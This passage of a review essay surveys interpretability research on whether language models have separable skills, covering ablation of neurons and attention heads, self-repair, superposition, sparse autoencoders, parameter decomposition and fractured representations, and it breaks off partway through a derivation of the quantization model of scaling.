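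Language is the most clearly separable of the four domains. Switching off its neurons barely affected the other three, and switching off theirs lowered scores on language tasks by only 0.4 points. Han and colleagues also asked one model how being left in a hot car would change a rubber band. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when they switched off its language neurons, and it wrote fluently but got the physics wrong when they switched off its physical reasoning neurons. They switched off 5% of the neurons here, fifty times as many as in the main experiment.

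Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which alone could make their neurons overlap. To check, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but failed nearly all the reasoning tasks. The pattern was weak in GPT-2 and came almost entirely from the language tasks. In the large models, domain still predicted neuron overlap after they adjusted for how similar the prompts were in meaning. But these checks compared only the prompts. Many formal reasoning tasks have numerical answers, so neurons that help write numbers could account for some of their overlap.

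Minimal pairs also hide much of what tasks have in common. Every task requires the model to recognise a question and answer in the right form. A neuron that does this equally well for both prompts has an attribution score of zero, however badly the model would fail without it. The lists therefore contain neurons that help the model choose between two particular answers. Those neurons are fairly specific to a domain, but they may be a small part of what each task uses.

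How much performance drops depends heavily on the type of ablation. Han and colleagues compared three types in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model. The table gives the points lost on other tasks in the same domain.

| Neurons damaged | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

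With mean or zero ablation, scores on tasks in other domains fell by less than one point, so the damage remained selective. But the model kept most of its ability in a domain without that domain's top neurons. The large losses in the main experiment came partly from feeding the model misleading signals.

### Subjects and languages in three smaller models

Armstrong and colleagues studied three models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the same procedure on two sets of domains. One set covered quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The other covered English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

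None of the 939,008 neurons across the three models had more than 60% of its activity in one academic subject. In 99% of neurons, the largest share for any subject was below 39%. With languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons exceeded 60%.

They then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for each domain and compared the damage with the effect of zeroing the same number of random neurons. For languages and code, they measured the probability the model gave to each next piece of real text. Zeroing a language's own neurons cut this probability by an average factor of about 6 in the smallest model and 29 in the largest, while the other languages were almost unaffected. The most extreme case was Chinese in the 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, where the probability fell by a factor of about 5,000 and English hardly changed.

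Ablation was much less selective for academic subjects than for languages. Zeroing the elementary science neurons, for instance, hurt every subject. Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage grids as flat and write that no model lost more than 2.4 times as much accuracy on the damaged subject as on the others. Their averages don't fit that limit. Across the three models, accuracy fell by 0.121 to 0.181 on the damaged subject and by 0.031 to 0.076 on the others. The model that lost 0.031 on the others lost at least 0.121 on the damaged subject, a ratio of at least 3.9, so the damage was somewhat selective by subject.

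The lists of neurons for different languages had at most 0.3% in common. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a neuron's shares must add up to 100%, so it can't have a very high share for two domains. The lists for academic subjects also overlapped by less than 2%, even though damaging those neurons produced no clear separation. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns every neuron to exactly one module, based on which texts it is active for, so the modules would be disjoint in any network, however entangled it was.

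Armstrong and colleagues also tested the damaged models on 150 problems from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems written in ordinary English. Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. Zeroing the English neurons had a large effect in only one of the three models, where accuracy fell by 13 points. These results agree with Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and code tasks have many neurons in common. Both kinds of task might rely on step-by-step reasoning, or on something simpler such as handling digits and equations, which appear in both programs and worked solutions.

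A simple classifier could still identify the subject of a question from the network's activity with more than 85% accuracy. The model therefore represents the subject in the combined activity of many neurons rather than in dedicated neurons. Subjects might still have separate directions spread across shared neurons, which ablating neurons one at a time would not reveal.

### Why both results can be right

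| | Han and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | language and three kinds of reasoning | academic subjects; languages and code |
| Basis for choosing neurons | estimated effect on the answer | share of activity |
| Neurons damaged at once | 0.1% | 2% |
| Main type of ablation | counterfactual | zero |
| Model size (parameters) | 24 to 123 billion | 1.5 to 7 billion |

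The choice of domains probably matters most. Biology and history questions differ in topic, but both require a model to understand an English sentence, recall a fact and pick one of the options. Making a verb agree, multiplying two numbers and judging whether a chain will sink are different kinds of work. If networks are organised by kind of work, ablation would separate Han and colleagues' domains but not academic subjects. Goudarzi and colleagues' training experiments also suggested this kind of organisation, since practice transferred better between problems with the same method than between problems on the same topic.

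Armstrong and colleagues attribute their results to the training data. They suggest that Chinese text and program code use different symbols from English, so training on them repeatedly adjusts different neurons, whereas biology and physics texts share much of their vocabulary and adjust the same neurons. This explanation fits their two sets of domains but is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' results, where physical and social reasoning partly separate even though both sets of tasks are in everyday English. Han and colleagues suggest instead that separate neurons keep different kinds of processing from interfering with each other during both training and use. Neither team tested its explanation by training models on different mixtures of data.

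The method of choosing neurons also affects the result. Armstrong and colleagues averaged activity over every word of a question, so a neuron that fires only at the decisive word would have a low average and might be missed. They acknowledge that selecting neurons by their effects could find some that their method missed. Han and colleagues looked only at the last position before the answer and did not require the chosen neurons to be inactive in other domains, so a neuron equally active in all four domains could still be selected for one of them.

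The number of damaged neurons accounts for some of the remaining gap. When Han and colleagues widened their lists in Qwen2.5-32B, the damage became less selective:

| Neurons damaged | Points lost within the domain | Points lost in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

Armstrong and colleagues damaged 2% of neurons. With that much damage, the ratio in this model would be between 2.6 and 4.7. Their ratios for academic subjects are not very different.

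The effect of model size is less clear. Every model Han and colleagues tested was larger than any that Armstrong and colleagues tested, so comparing the studies can't isolate the effect of size. In Han and colleagues' study, the damage was no more selective in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that how separable tasks appear also depends on the size of the components being damaged. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each task they listed the most important components, first counting each attention head and each layer's whole block of neurons as one component, then counting neurons individually. They then damaged the components on one list at a time. With the large components, a task lost only 0.7 points more when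 they damaged its own list than when they damaged another task's, or 5.4 points more with a second way of scoring importance. With individual neurons, damaging a task's own list hurt it far more than damaging another task's. A block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use different neurons in the same block and still both fail when the whole block is damaged.

The lists of important neurons also changed from one question to the next. Li and Subramani found that the neurons important for at least half of a task's questions made up only about 4% of those important for a typical question. The lists of large components depended more on the scoring method than on the task. The two methods' lists for the same task overlapped by 23%, while a single method's lists for different tasks overlapped by 56%.

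### Attention heads that serve one task or many

Attention heads are few enough to test in large numbers. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and between 512 and 1,920 heads each. They did not test the heads one at a time. They switched off random groups of heads, measured accuracy after each, and fitted

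y = β_0 + Φx + ε

Here y lists the accuracy in each trial, β_0 is the accuracy of the model with every head on, and Φ records which heads were off in each trial. The unknown x gives the effect of switching off each head, and ε is noise. The fit penalises large values of x, so most heads get an estimated effect of zero. About 100 trials were usually enough to find heads that mattered, whereas testing every head of Llama-3.1-8B separately takes 1,024.

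They then zeroed the five most important heads for each of four capabilities. The table shows the points lost in two of the models, with the average loss on four tests of general knowledge and language in brackets.

| Capability | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 40.6 (1.0) | 60.5 (1.0) |
| Writing code | 11.7 (0.7) | 34.9 (3.7) |
| Swearing | 80.0 (0.5) | 61.2 (0.3) |
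| Rhyming | 18.3 (2.7) | 27.7 (3.6) |

Five heads are less than 1% of either model's total, so this is evidence that a capability can depend on a very small part of a model. In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads accounted for 35 of the points lost on word problems. Earlier research had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. A model that can't look up the numbers will fail at arithmetic even if it can still add. Bair and colleagues confirm that these heads aren't enough on their own, since a network with little besides its task-specific heads performed poorly.

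This experiment is the closest thing inside a network to the missing-piece argument, because removing one small part eliminates most of the capability while everything else stays in place. But it doesn't show that developers could build a network without that part and add it at the end, since the other components learned to work alongside it.

Bair and colleagues found that some heads, which they call *universal heads*, matter for nearly every task. Most are in the first two layers. Zeroing one such head in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its maths score by 81 points, its code score by 63 and its general test score by 38, and the model often repeated itself or produced nonsense. Universal heads are like household consumption in Simon's economy, the exception that links otherwise separate sectors. Bair and colleagues removed these heads from their lists before measuring how specific the remaining ones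 were, so their results show that task-specific heads exist but not that most important heads are task-specific.

The two smaller Llama models also had heads that seemed to serve a test format. Zeroing one of them reduced scores to the level of guessing on both a broad academic test and a test of hazardous knowledge, which use similarly structured multiple-choice questions, but did not affect general performance. Bair and colleagues found no such head in the 8-billion-parameter model. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two smaller models, is also among the three that Armstrong and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions. Every academic subject in that model may therefore depend on the same components for choosing an option, which would make it harder to damage one subject alone.

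Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise capabilities more strongly, but their figures support this only weakly. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, lost 23 points on word problems, while a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family lost 32.

Li and Li (2026), in *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, tested how much the results of ablation depend on the rule for picking heads. They studied counting, judging position, comparing sizes and comparing distances in models that answer questions about images. They measured separability as the damage to the intended skill minus the damage to the worst-affected other skill. A negative score means that the heads chosen for one skill matter more to another.

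| Rule for choosing heads in Qwen2.5-VL | Separability |
|---|---|
| the 20 most important heads for each skill | −4.7 |
| the same, without heads chosen for more than one skill | 8.4 |
| heads much more important to one skill than to any other | 28.4 |

They chose the heads on one set of questions and measured separability on another, so the high score is not just a product of searching. The model has some separable heads, so a researcher can damage one skill cleanly by switching them off. But the heads a skill relies on most are often shared with other skills.

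Answer format also confounds this kind of study. Li and Li chose heads using questions that called for a written answer such as "4 people". Separability was 40.1 on new questions of that type but only 6.7 on questions that called for a letter, so part of the apparent counting skill was the ability to write out the answer.

### Plaut's objection

Even a perfect double dissociation can occur in a network with no modules for the two abilities. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed this with a small neural network that learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning. He wanted to explain why some people with brain damage have more trouble reading abstract words such as "role", while others have more trouble with concrete words such as "rope".

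The network represented each meaning as a set of features, and concrete words had more of them. *Commentary on Thomas* explains the effect of this difference in terms of two sets of connections. One set led from spelling towards meaning, and the other ran back and forth within the meaning part of the network, where features could help fill in missing ones. Concrete words got more help from this filling in, while abstract words depended more on the connections from spelling. Damage to the spelling connections therefore tended to hurt abstract words more, while damage to the filling-in connections tended to hurt concrete words more. Every word used both sets of connections, although the usual reasoning would conclude from these results that the network has one module for abstract words and another for concrete words.

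Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the experiment in a simpler network with no hidden layer, to leave less room for modules to form. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and deleted 10% to 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete words at every level of damage, so the same set of connections produced both halves of a double dissociation. Damage to the connections within the meaning layer caused selective deficits only in concrete words, so even this simple network had developed a partial division of labour.

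Chance can produce such patterns in a small network, where losing a few connections may happen to hurt one kind of word more than another. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes them as the tails of a bell curve, which look meaningful only if researchers pick out the extreme cases. This part of the objection has little force against Han and colleagues, who chose neurons by their estimated effects, averaged over hundreds of pairs of tasks, and found the same pattern in six models.

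The point about unequal dependence is more serious. Word problems depend heavily on heads that look up numbers, and rhyming presumably doesn't. Damaging those heads selectively impairs maths, but they need not be a maths module, just as Plaut's spelling connections were not a module for abstract words. Ablation can show that two capabilities depend on a part to different degrees, but researchers have to study how the part works to learn what it does, as they did in the earlier work on the two number-reading heads. Chater similarly concludes that each case of selective damage in patients should be judged on its merits, alongside other evidence.

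Two skills count as separable within a model if damage can remove one and spare the other, whether or not either has a dedicated module. The objection is therefore a weaker challenge to separability than to the further claim that each selective loss removes one self-contained skill.

### Self-repair

Networks can also compensate for damage while running. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, switched off one attention layer of a language model at a time and found that a later layer often increased its contribution to the answer. This happened even in models trained without *dropout*, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and can help networks learn to cope with missing parts.

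Researchers can measure how much of the loss a network repairs when a single head is removed. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and each head adds directly to that score. If a head adds 1.0 to the score of the correct word, removing it should lower the score by 1.0. If the score falls by only 0.6, the rest of the network has made up 0.4. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this method to a model with a billion parameters and found that the network repaired part of the loss for many heads, especially those in later layers, but rarely all of it. Repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, so it can't be explained entirely by later heads or neurons taking over.

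*Copy Suppression* (2023) examines one case in GPT-2. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads copy the right name to the output, while two others normally suppress such copying. When the researchers removed the three copying heads, the model recovered some of the lost performance, and 39% of that recovery came from the other two heads suppressing less because there was less copying to suppress. Those two heads did not take over the copying themselves.

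Self-repair makes some entries in a damage grid too small, because the network can still do the task another way. Bair and colleagues' method can have the same problem, because it adds up the effects of separate heads and treats any interaction between them as noise. It would underestimate the effects of two heads that can each compensate for the loss of the other.

Repair by other parts of the model may also help explain why Han and colleagues saw such small losses from zero and mean ablation. When a neuron is silenced, others may be able to compensate, but when it sends a misleading signal, they also have to counteract that signal. The results can't show how much of the difference comes from repair and how much from the misleading signals. Either way, a large loss that random damage doesn't cause is good evidence that the model was relying on the ablated part, whereas a small loss may mean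 only that the model had another route to the answer.

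## Separate directions within shared neurons

Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons devoted to any subject, but a classifier could still identify the subject of a question from the network's activity. A skill might be stored in the same way, along a direction in the network's activity that spans many neurons. Some researchers look for such directions by choosing two skills and trying to separate them. Others split all of a network's activity or weights into parts, then check what the parts do.

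### Two signals in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and carries two independent signals, a for arithmetic and b for French. If each signal had its own neuron, ablation would separate them easily. Now rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees. Leaving out a constant factor of √2, the neurons' outputs are

n₁ = a − b and n₂ = a + b

If a is 3 and b is 1, the neurons output 2 and 4. Later layers can still recover both signals exactly, since a is half the sum of the outputs and b is half their difference. But zeroing the first neuron changes the outputs to 0 and 4, from which later layers would compute a = 2 and b = 2, both wrong. Zeroing the other neuron also corrupts both signals, so neuron ablation makes arithmetic and French look thoroughly entangled.

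Yet subtracting 3 from the activity of both neurons removes arithmetic alone. That leaves −1 and 1, so a is 0 and b is still 1. The subtraction erases all activity along the direction (1, 1), which carries arithmetic, and preserves activity along (−1, 1), which carries French. The two signals can therefore be separated by direction, but not by individual neuron.

The directions need not be at right angles. If two neurons output a + b and b, no rotation gives the signals a and b their own axes, but a linear map that shears the space can, by subtracting the second output from the first.

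A harder case is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. This works as long as few features are active at once. For example, two neurons can store three features in directions 120 degrees apart. Erasing one direction removes a quarter of the squared length of each of the other two features. The remainders point in opposite directions, so they cancel when both features are equally active. No choice of axes can prevent this, because two neurons have room for only two independent directions.

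The damage is smaller in a wide layer. Erasing one direction weakens another feature by the square of the cosine of the angle between them. For random directions in a layer of 100 neurons, that cosine is typically about 0.1, so the loss is about 1%. Superposition therefore rules out perfectly clean removal but allows something close to Simon's near decomposability. But the losses add up if a skill uses many directions. Erasing 30 random directions in the same layer would weaken every other feature by about 30%.

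### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned the idea of hidden directions into a test. They multiply a layer's activity h by a matrix Q and split the result into blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

Block A should contain what one skill needs, block B what the other needs, and the last block everything else. They allow three kinds of matrix, each including the one before:

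- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each skill must have neurons of its own.
- A rotation gives each skill its own directions, at right angles to those of the other skill.
- A general linear map also allows directions at other angles, with a limit on how much more it can stretch one direction than another.

Their main experiments used small recurrent networks of 256 neurons, which process a sequence step by step and carry their activity forward. One set of networks learned 11 tasks from neuroscience, including "Anti" (point away from a stimulus) and "DM1" (say which of two stimuli is stronger). To find Q for a pair of tasks, Saha and colleagues trained it together with two linear readouts until block A alone gave the right answers on one task and block B alone gave them on the other. They then ran the network on new trials, and at every time step they applied Q, set one block to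 zero and converted the activity back.

They score the result with a double dissociation index. Each ablation has a target loss, the drop in accuracy on the task it should impair, and a collateral loss on the other task:

DDI = max(0, smaller target loss − larger collateral loss)

The invented table of damage to arithmetic and French would score 0.65 − 0.02, or 0.63. The index is zero if the damage either ablation does to its target is no greater than the worst collateral damage.

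| Neuron type and tasks | Neurons | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, Anti and DM1 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, Anti and DM1 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | near 0 | near 0 | 0.28 |

The outputs of softplus neurons are never negative and can be close to zero, while those of tanh neurons range from −1 to 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied mainly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. The skills were still partly separable in the tanh networks, although earlier researchers had concluded from the difference in percentages that such networks lack modular structure. Searching for the best grouping of tanh neurons raised the index only to 0.08, but a rotation raised it to 0.37 and a general linear map to 0.47. A researcher who relied on ablating neurons would have classed the skills as entangled.

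The bottom row comes from ten networks given the equivalent of moving coloured dots and trained to judge either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. The intact networks were right 87% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so an index of 0.28 is about three quarters of the highest possible score. Removing the motion block cut accuracy to 51% on motion but only to 84% on colour. Removing the colour block cut it to 56% on colour and 85% on motion. Removing the remaining block lowered accuracy to 72% on both tasks, so the two skills also depend on something they share.

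Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the motion signal, and another for colour. Each direction accounted for about 77% of the variance in its signal. Erasing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so researchers can read information from a direction that the network hardly relies on.

That result matters for their experiments on larger models, where they did not measure task performance after ablation. They looked for separate directions for content and style in vision models, and for syntax and meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The tests measured retrieval, although the paper's abstract describes the results as dissociations under ablation. For each sentence, they checked whether its nearest neighbours in the syntax block had the same grammatical structure and whether those in the meaning block were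 paraphrases.

In Pythia-410M, the syntax block's advantage at finding a sentence with matching grammar was 0.33 for permutations, 0.85 for rotations and 0.94 for general linear maps, where 0 means that both blocks did equally well. The meaning block's advantage at finding paraphrases was 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66, in the same order. In a vision model, Swin-Base, permutations barely separated content from style, while general linear maps separated them well. But the maps were trained to place matching examples close together, so the retrieval tests mainly show that this training carried over to new examples. They can't show whether the language model would keep its ability to process meaning after losing its syntax directions. Saha and colleagues call behavioural tests of this kind a natural next step.

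### Could a flexible search separate anything?

A general linear map for 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so searching for one might produce a dissociation that reflects the search more than the network. During training, Saha and colleagues also saved the version of each map that scored highest on a rough substitute for the dissociation index, which favored maps that showed a dissociation. Testing on new trials guards against maps that fit only the training examples, and they also ran several other controls.

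In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. For each learned map, 100 random maps stretched the space by exactly the same amounts but in random directions, and these averaged 0.0009. This is a fairly weak test, because the random maps were not optimised. Repeating the whole search with the correct answers shuffled among the trials gave an average of 0.010. In Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels likewise reduced the separation to about chance.

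Shuffling destroys any relation between the activity and the task, so these results show that the search needs a real signal, but not that it would fail when two real skills share the same machinery. The most informative control used pairs of tasks that overlap by design. It paired DM1 with a version that has a delay between the stimuli, and with a version that has distracting stimuli to ignore. The index never exceeded 0.052 for either pair, even with the most favourable settings. The result was similar in a vision model, where the method separated the content of digit images from their style but couldn't separate it from the digit's identity, because the content determines the identity.

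These controls address the worry reasonably well for small networks and two skills at a time. But the missing-piece argument is about models with many skills, and Saha and colleagues leave open whether their method works for more than two. For example, a rotation that separates arithmetic from French might not isolate the directions for law.

### Searching without naming the skills

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no list of skills. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activity x from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

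x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a direction, and each z measures how strongly that direction is active. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the z values, so most z values are zero for any one word. The dictionary often has 32 times as many directions as the layer has neurons, to allow for superposition. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction and try to name it.

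A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activity well and still miss most of the directions that produced it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activity made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were active much more often than others, four leading designs each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

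Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while forcing each direction to stay near a random starting point. For one design, this reduced the variance explained only from 0.85 to 0.79. Scores for how easily a language model could describe the directions fell from 0.90 to 0.87, and scores for editing facts by changing them were about the same, at 0.73 against 0.72. The constraint was fairly loose, since each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees. With completely fixed random directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58. They present their results as a criticism of the usual tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Training clearly helps on some data. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies numerical summaries of places on Earth, trained sets of directions left 2.7% of the variance unexplained,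 while random sets left 22%.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that even a tiny reconstruction error can be misleading. In a vision model, a few image positions had such large activations that a single direction carried 96.2% of the variance. The autoencoder left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but that was equal to about a third of the 3.8% outside that direction.

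The dictionary also varies between training runs. In one of that paper's vision experiments, only 28.5% of the directions found in one run had a close match in another run that differed only in its random starting point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that autoencoders can behave alike without finding the same features. If the directions were a network's real components, different runs should find mostly the same ones.

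### Taking apart the weights

*Parameter decomposition* breaks up the network's weights instead of its activity. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes another. They train these pieces so that as few as possible are needed for each word, and so that the model's output stays the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is switched off. An earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tried random combinations, and Bushnaq and colleagues also search for the combinations that disrupt the output most. This addresses a weakness of ordinary ablation, where two parts that cancel each other out can look unnecessary if researchers only remove them together.

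The method split a small language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 working pieces, of which the model needed 205 on average at each position in the text. Many of the pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads, so ablating whole heads would have mixed their effects with those of other pieces.

The decomposition is still rough. The original model's average prediction error was 2.71. The error was 2.72 with all the pieces switched on, but between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, with only the pieces that the method judged necessary. The original model was that inaccurate after only 8% to 12% of its training compute. For comparison, replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder made its error equivalent to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The decomposition also failed a test that searched for the most harmful combination of supposedly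 unneeded pieces. The output had changed moderately after 20 search steps (a divergence of 0.83), but bore almost no relation to the original after 160 (25.3).

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tested the method on larger models and found that the pieces were barely easier to interpret than expected by chance. The paper instead proposes a decomposition that ties the weights to features in the network's activity.

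### Is there a component for planning?

The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues could interpret are much narrower than the skills on a forecaster's list. They help the model close brackets, choose between "his" and "her", or detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". This looks more like Thomson's many small elements than a short list of skills, although a model this small has few advanced skills to find.

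Components that seem to match a broad skill may actually match something simpler. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined directions that were more active during reasoning than in other text. They inserted words associated with reasoning into ordinary text to test whether the words alone would activate the directions. For the directions that the words did not activate, a language model wrote passages that activated them but contained no reasoning, and rephrased real reasoning so that it no longer activated them. The results suggest that such directions often track wording that tends to accompany reasoning.

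Rhyming poetry provides a cleaner test of planning. A model could improvise, choosing the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme beforehand and write towards it. Researchers at Anthropic reported that one of the company's models plans its rhymes beforehand. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tests that result on openly available models and notes that nobody outside the company had checked it from start to finish. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reproduces rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argues that planning appears as models grow.

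Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied models from three families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, the researchers could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the end of the previous line, more reliably in larger models. But when they replaced that activity, only Gemma-3-27B's choice of rhyme changed substantially. The other models kept attending to the word they had to rhyme with. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect.

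Those heads support a kind of planning, but they do so by carrying a rhyme from one line to the next. Nobody has shown that removing them would make the model worse at planning a journey or a piece of software. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) looks for more general signs of planning by training classifiers to predict properties of a reasoning step, such as how far ahead the model plans in it. Each classifier uses all the sparse features of the step together, so even an accurate one would not identify a planning component. None of these searches has yet found a component whose removal impairs planning in general and spares other skills.

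### Fractured and entangled representations

The search for separable components may fail because the network doesn't have them. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training produces *fractured entangled representations*. A skill is fractured if the network has several disconnected versions of it for different contexts, such as one way of adding for physics and another for calculus. It is entangled if those versions are mixed up with unrelated functions. They compare this to messy software full of copied and pasted code. Their ideal is a *unified factored representation*, in which the network has one version of each function and keeps independent functions separate.

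If they are right, this is a bigger problem for the missing-piece argument than shared neurons alone. Improving a model's addition in calculus would not improve its addition in physics, and might damage something unrelated. A skill would be present in some contexts and missing in others, so it could hardly be the last skill left to add.

Their main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so a researcher can display the activity of every neuron as an image. On the website Picbreeder, people bred these networks over many generations by selecting pictures they liked, and one of the resulting networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to copy the skull by the usual method of gradual error correction. The two pictures look identical,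 but the neurons behind them differ. Most neurons in the bred network show symmetrical patterns, and some correspond to the eyes or mouth, while those in the trained network show an irregular patchwork. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the trained network it distorts the whole picture.

One objection is that the trained network might look just as tidy when viewed along the right directions, like the two rotated signals. Kumar and colleagues think this unlikely, because its neurons contain fine, irregular detail that looks little like a skull. They also displayed the activity along its principal components and changed the weights in random directions, which does not depend on any choice of axes. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the bred one still changed in meaningful ways. This answers the objection for the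 skull, but Kumar and colleagues did not search for directions that separate two particular functions, as Saha and colleagues did.

The comparison also favours the bred network in one respect. The target was that network's own output, so a tidy solution was certain to exist, which isn't guaranteed for most tasks. People had also spent many generations selecting pictures that varied in interesting ways.

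The evidence from language models is thin. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but gave a total of 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different methods of adding for different objects. It could equally have used one method of adding but read the numbers less reliably from the sentence about animals. Newer models rarely make such mistakes, but Kumar and colleagues reply that better answers need not mean better organisation, since the copied skull is also perfect even though the network that produces it is poorly organised. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes this point more formally by describing two representations that agree on all observed data but respond differently to interventions, which means benchmarks alone can't show how a model is organised.

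Han and colleagues found that even tasks in the same domain rely mostly on different neurons, which may hint at fracture in large models. But tasks as different as arithmetic and logic may just need different functions.

Later work suggests that ordinary training does not inevitably cause fracture. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that ordinary training can produce well-organised picture networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues added a second network that learns the regular patterns in the first network's activity and rewards the first network for following them. Picture networks trained this way were visibly more orderly. A small transformer trained this way on modular division also needed less than a tenth as many training steps to solve problems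 it had not seen.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether a network's organisation affects what it loses when it learns something new. One example was the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. In a network built by hand to use the symmetry, changing one weight makes both sides of the V steeper. They repeatedly trained such networks to change the slope and then change it back, using only the right-hand side, and checked the left-hand side. The hand-built networks forgot much less than ordinary trained ones, and networks bred on Picbreeder showed a similar advantage. However, a new slope too far from the old one could break the symmetry, even though a symmetrical network could in principle have produced that slope.

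Lehman and Stanley also note that a network can often be well organised in more than one way. The same V between −1 and 1 could be part of a repeating zigzag, and a network organised around the zigzag might make it easy to vary the frequency instead of the slope. Two equally well-organised models could therefore have different sets of separable skills, and a new skill that fits into one might disrupt the other.

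## Whether skills are learned one at a time

A network might learn skills at different times even if it has no separate part for each one. A developer would then see abilities appear one by one during training, as the missing-piece argument assumes. Most of the evidence comes from small artificial tasks, because researchers can define the skills in advance and record when a network learns each one.

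### Discrete units and a smooth curve

A language model's *loss* is its average error in predicting text. Loss usually falls smoothly as a model trains, and also as models get larger. The decline with size roughly follows a *power law*, in which each doubling of size removes the same fraction of the loss that can still be removed. This smoothness looks like evidence against the idea that a model either has a skill or lacks it.

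Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed that the two are compatible. They proposed that networks learn indivisible units of knowledge or skill, which they called *quanta*. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most useful ones first. The third assumption is that the frequencies with which predictions need the quanta follow a power law:

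p_k = C k^−(α+1)

Here p_k is the fraction of predictions that need the k-th most common quantum, α is a positive constant, and C makes the fractions add up to 1. In the simplest version, each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

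The sum in brackets is the fraction of predictions whose quantum is still missing. It is close to the area under the curve C k^−(α+1) from n onwards, which is (C/α) n^−α. So

L_n ≈ a + (b − a)(C/α) n^−α

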